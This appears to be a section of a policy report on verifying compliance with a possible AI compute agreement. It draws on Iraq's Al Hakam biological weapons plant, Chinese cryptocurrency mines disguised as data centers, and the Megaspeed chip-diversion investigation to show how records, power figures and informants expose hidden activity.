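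On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them in weapons. Five weeks later, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads, and handed over a large collection of documents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

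Iraq admitted to making the agents before Kamel defected, although his defection is often credited with exposing the program. The purchase records came first, and they were effective partly because foreign companies held them. Even so, the admission came seven years after the imports and almost four years after inspectors first visited the plant.

A surplus at a data center would be far less striking than Iraq's purchases, which were about 200 times what its hospitals used in a year. The equipment at the example site with 30,000 declared H100s can support only 2.4 times the load those chips need, and ordinary data centers in Texas often have a gap that large. Iraq also could not plausibly claim to be stocking up for future decades, because its purchases would spoil. A transformer lasts for decades, so an operator can plausibly say that it is for later.

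The drums may be the more useful lesson. Inspectors looked at the form of the goods as well as the quantity, and the drums pointed to industrial production. The equivalent at a data center would be high-density racks bought for ordinary servers, because planned growth in ordinary computing wouldn't explain the need for such racks.

### Cryptocurrency mines presented as data centers

Cryptocurrency miners run thousands of specialized computers around the clock to earn digital coins. Like an AI training cluster, a mine draws a lot of power in a small space, and it may look like an ordinary data center. Chinese local governments offered data centers cheap electricity and subsidies, so miners had a reason to describe their projects as cloud computing or big data.

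China's central government called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021. Officials expected to find some mines in registered data centers. That month, Inner Mongolia published draft rules under which data centers and cloud companies caught mining would lose their preferential treatment and their place in the regional electricity market. In September, the central government banned new mines and ordered existing ones to close.

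The best-documented case is in Fuzhou, Jiangxi province (not the larger Fuzhou on the coast). Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party secretary, brought in Jiumu Group Genesis Technology, which presented itself as a data center business. According to Chinese state media, the company ran more than 160,000 cryptocurrency mining machines and used about 10% of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. Xiao had city departments falsify statistical reports and reclassify the company's electricity use.

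China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Xiao in May 2021, about four years after the project began. In August 2023, a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The conviction is public record, but the technical details come from Chinese official accounts that outsiders have not been able to check.

At about 1.3 kW each, which was typical at the time, all 160,000 machines would have drawn about 210 MW, enough to power about 150,000 H100s at Meta's figure of 1.39 kW per chip. The grid company must have metered this load to bill for it, but higher authorities relying on the city's statistics would have seen it in the wrong category.

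Treaty inspectors would face the same problem if they accepted summaries from the government they were inspecting. They would need each customer's original meter readings. They could also compare a city's total load with its factory output and population, because moving load from one category to another doesn't change the total.

Mining computers are easier to identify than an AI cluster. They do nothing else, so an inspector would recognize them on sight, whereas undeclared AI servers may look the same as declared ones. Most miners also have to stay in contact with a pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and shares the earnings, but a training cluster needs no regular contact with outsiders. In late 2021, the communications regulator in Jiangsu province used traffic between miners and pools to find about 4,500 internet addresses involved in mining. It estimated their combined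 consumption at 260,000 kWh a day, an average load of only 11 MW.

Another difference is that China's central government wanted to find the mines, which lower-level officials were hiding. Under an AI agreement, the government itself might be the violator, and its anti-corruption agency would be unlikely to expose the project.

### Megaspeed's chips and the sites meant to hold them

Megaspeed, which split from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023, rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. US rules ban the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China without a license but allow companies elsewhere to rent them to Chinese customers. US investigators want to know whether all of Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia.

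Suspicion of Megaspeed began with the number of chips it imported. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company imported 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and did not explain where the rest of the money came from. Bloomberg found that the data centers it could identify did not match the number of chips.

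Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that the operator of Megaspeed's largest site, in Malaysia, had set aside 68.4 MW for the company. At Meta's figures for power per chip, that would support about 49,000 H100s or 39,000 GB200s. Running all 136,000 chips would take between 190 and 240 MW. The largest site could therefore have powered about a third of them, and the other sites together would have needed more than 120 MW.

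This calculation is rough. Nobody has published the capacity of all the other sites, and the 68.4 MW may have been a reservation for space that was not yet ready. The customs totals could also count the same equipment twice if it passed through both countries.

More than half of the imported chips belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. According to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centers. An Nvidia official said the chipmaker had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centers.

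A plausible innocent explanation is that the chips were in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system covering Southeast Asia was due to start. A company that expected the rules to tighten might well have bought chips before it had anywhere to run them. The US government later scrapped the permit system.

Megaspeed appeared to have more chips than its known power supply could run. Ordinary overbuilding can't explain this mismatch, because it leaves power unused, as it has in Texas and Malaysia. Choy, a Malaysian journalist, reported that Malaysia's data centers were drawing 603 MW in June 2025, about 47% of their declared maximum. An excess of chips has fewer possible explanations. The chips may be in storage or at sites the company has not disclosed, they may have been resold, or the records may be wrong.

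#### What officials found

US officials started asking questions before any of these figures were public. An Arabic summary of *New York Times* reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, says a US export control officer visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers in September 2024 because of the size of the company's purchases. In a letter to the Commerce Department, US senator Tom Cotton (2025) cites the newspaper's account of chips still in their boxes at the site. Officials worried that Megaspeed might ship these chips elsewhere after the visit. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

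Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025) reports that in other smuggling cases, US authorities found that companies had removed chips from servers after an inspection. A boxed chip is also weaker evidence than a chip in a working server, because inspectors can read its serial number but can't use a power meter to check that it stays on site.

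The clearest official account of the Megaspeed case is a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement.

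In November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell them goods covered by US export rules and should expect a refusal. The department based this on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

Malaysia has not reached a conclusion either. A Megaspeed subsidiary could import AI chips there without a permit, but since July 2025 Malaysia has required one to send advanced US chips out of the country. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, the trade ministry never gave the subsidiary an export permit and is working with customs officials to find out whether any of the imported chips left the country.

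Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which it called itself a legitimate company and said there was no evidence of illegal transfers. Mint's *What is Megaspeed?* reports that nearly a year later, the company said inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no violations, and that it was considering legal action. Nvidia said in 2025 that its visits had found the chips where they should be. In mid-December it said, more cautiously, that it had identified "substantially" all of them. Nvidia had an interest in the findings because it had sold the chips through its partners.

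#### The Shanghai site

Some restricted chips reached a data center in China linked to Alice Huang, although nobody has shown that they came from Megaspeed. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes loan documents for two companies at the Yangtze River Delta Project in Shanghai. The companies reported a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips. Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which would not say who had bought it.

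One of the two companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, says that it provides services to Megaspeed. In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors an image of the Shanghai project as its largest data center, giving the location only as a "specific area." Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips there. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the documents account for fewer than 400, far fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported. But the documents cover only equipment that the companies used to borrow money, so the site may hold many more.

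Two of Bloomberg's checks would be useful to treaty inspectors. The first compared the computing power in the site's construction plans with its energy supply. Bloomberg concluded that Chinese chips could hardly deliver so much computing from so little power. The ratio can help identify chips because Epoch AI estimates that the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia gets little more than half as much computing from each megawatt as Google's site in Omaha. An operator may build less than it planned, so the ratio gives inspectors a reason to ask which chips it intends to use but doesn't prove that it has more efficient ones.

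The second check concerned a shipment from Malaysia to the other company, Shanghai Kezhan, in May 2025. The customs document described the goods as storage chassis but gave the product code for computing servers. At about $264,000 each, the units cost far too much for storage chassis and about as much as servers with advanced Nvidia chips. The shipment was worth $11 million, so it contained about 42 units. An official who read only the description would have had no reason to look further.

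Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses to ship its most advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, with exemptions for US companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. If each application names the data center that will house the chips, officials could check that center's power capacity before the chips leave, instead of waiting two years for customs totals to add up.

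### Records, access and informants

| Case | Declared activity | Hidden activity | Mismatch | Time to exposure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Research reactors | Uranium enrichment, plutonium | Work in undeclared buildings | About 9 years | Defector, satellite images, unrestricted access |
| Al Hakam | Animal feed | Anthrax, botulinum toxin | Growth media for almost 200 years of hospital use | About 7 years | Suppliers' records, then a defector |
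| Fuzhou | Data center | Cryptocurrency mining | About 10% of the city's electricity | About 4 years | Corruption investigation |
| Megaspeed | Cloud computing | None proven | 136,000 chips, known space for far fewer | Unresolved after more than 2 years | Customs and sales records, site visits |

Limited access did not expose any of these activities. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha for years, UNSCOM visited Al Hakam almost four years before Iraq's admission, and officials who saw Megaspeed's boxed chips could not tell where the chips would go next. Inspectors exposed the hidden work at Tuwaitha once they could go anywhere and had a defector's account of what to look for.

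Records were most useful when the suspect did not control them, as with the invoices from Iraq's suppliers. In Fuzhou, Xiao could change the statistics. At Megaspeed, purchase records led officials to visit, but it is still unclear where the chips went. Insiders were decisive in Iraq's nuclear case and confirmed the biological one. Public accounts don't say whether an informant prompted the Fuzhou investigation.

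These lessons come only from activities that somebody discovered or suspected. Suppose ten states hid clusters, and inspectors caught four of them within five years because of careless purchasing. A researcher who studied only those four would conclude that purchase records reveal hidden clusters and that concealment lasts at most five years. The times in the table are therefore probably shorter than the average for all hidden programs. Iraq might have kept its secrets longer if it had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

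Cryptocurrency mining shows some of what such a sample leaves out. Using location data from mining pools, researchers at the University of Cambridge found that China's apparent share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021 and was back above 20% in September. They suspected that miners had kept working in secret and had at first disguised their locations. Few of those mines became public cases like Fuzhou.

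A list of exposed violations also leaves out suspicions that proved wrong, including an important one about Iraq. In the late 1990s, UN inspectors still could not account for some of Iraq's growth media, and in 2003 US officials used the gap to argue that Iraq might have large stocks of anthrax. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no stocks and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed them in the early 1990s. The same kind of calculation had helped expose Al Hakam in 1995, but it was misleading in 2003, partly because Iraq had destroyed material without keeping records that could prove it.
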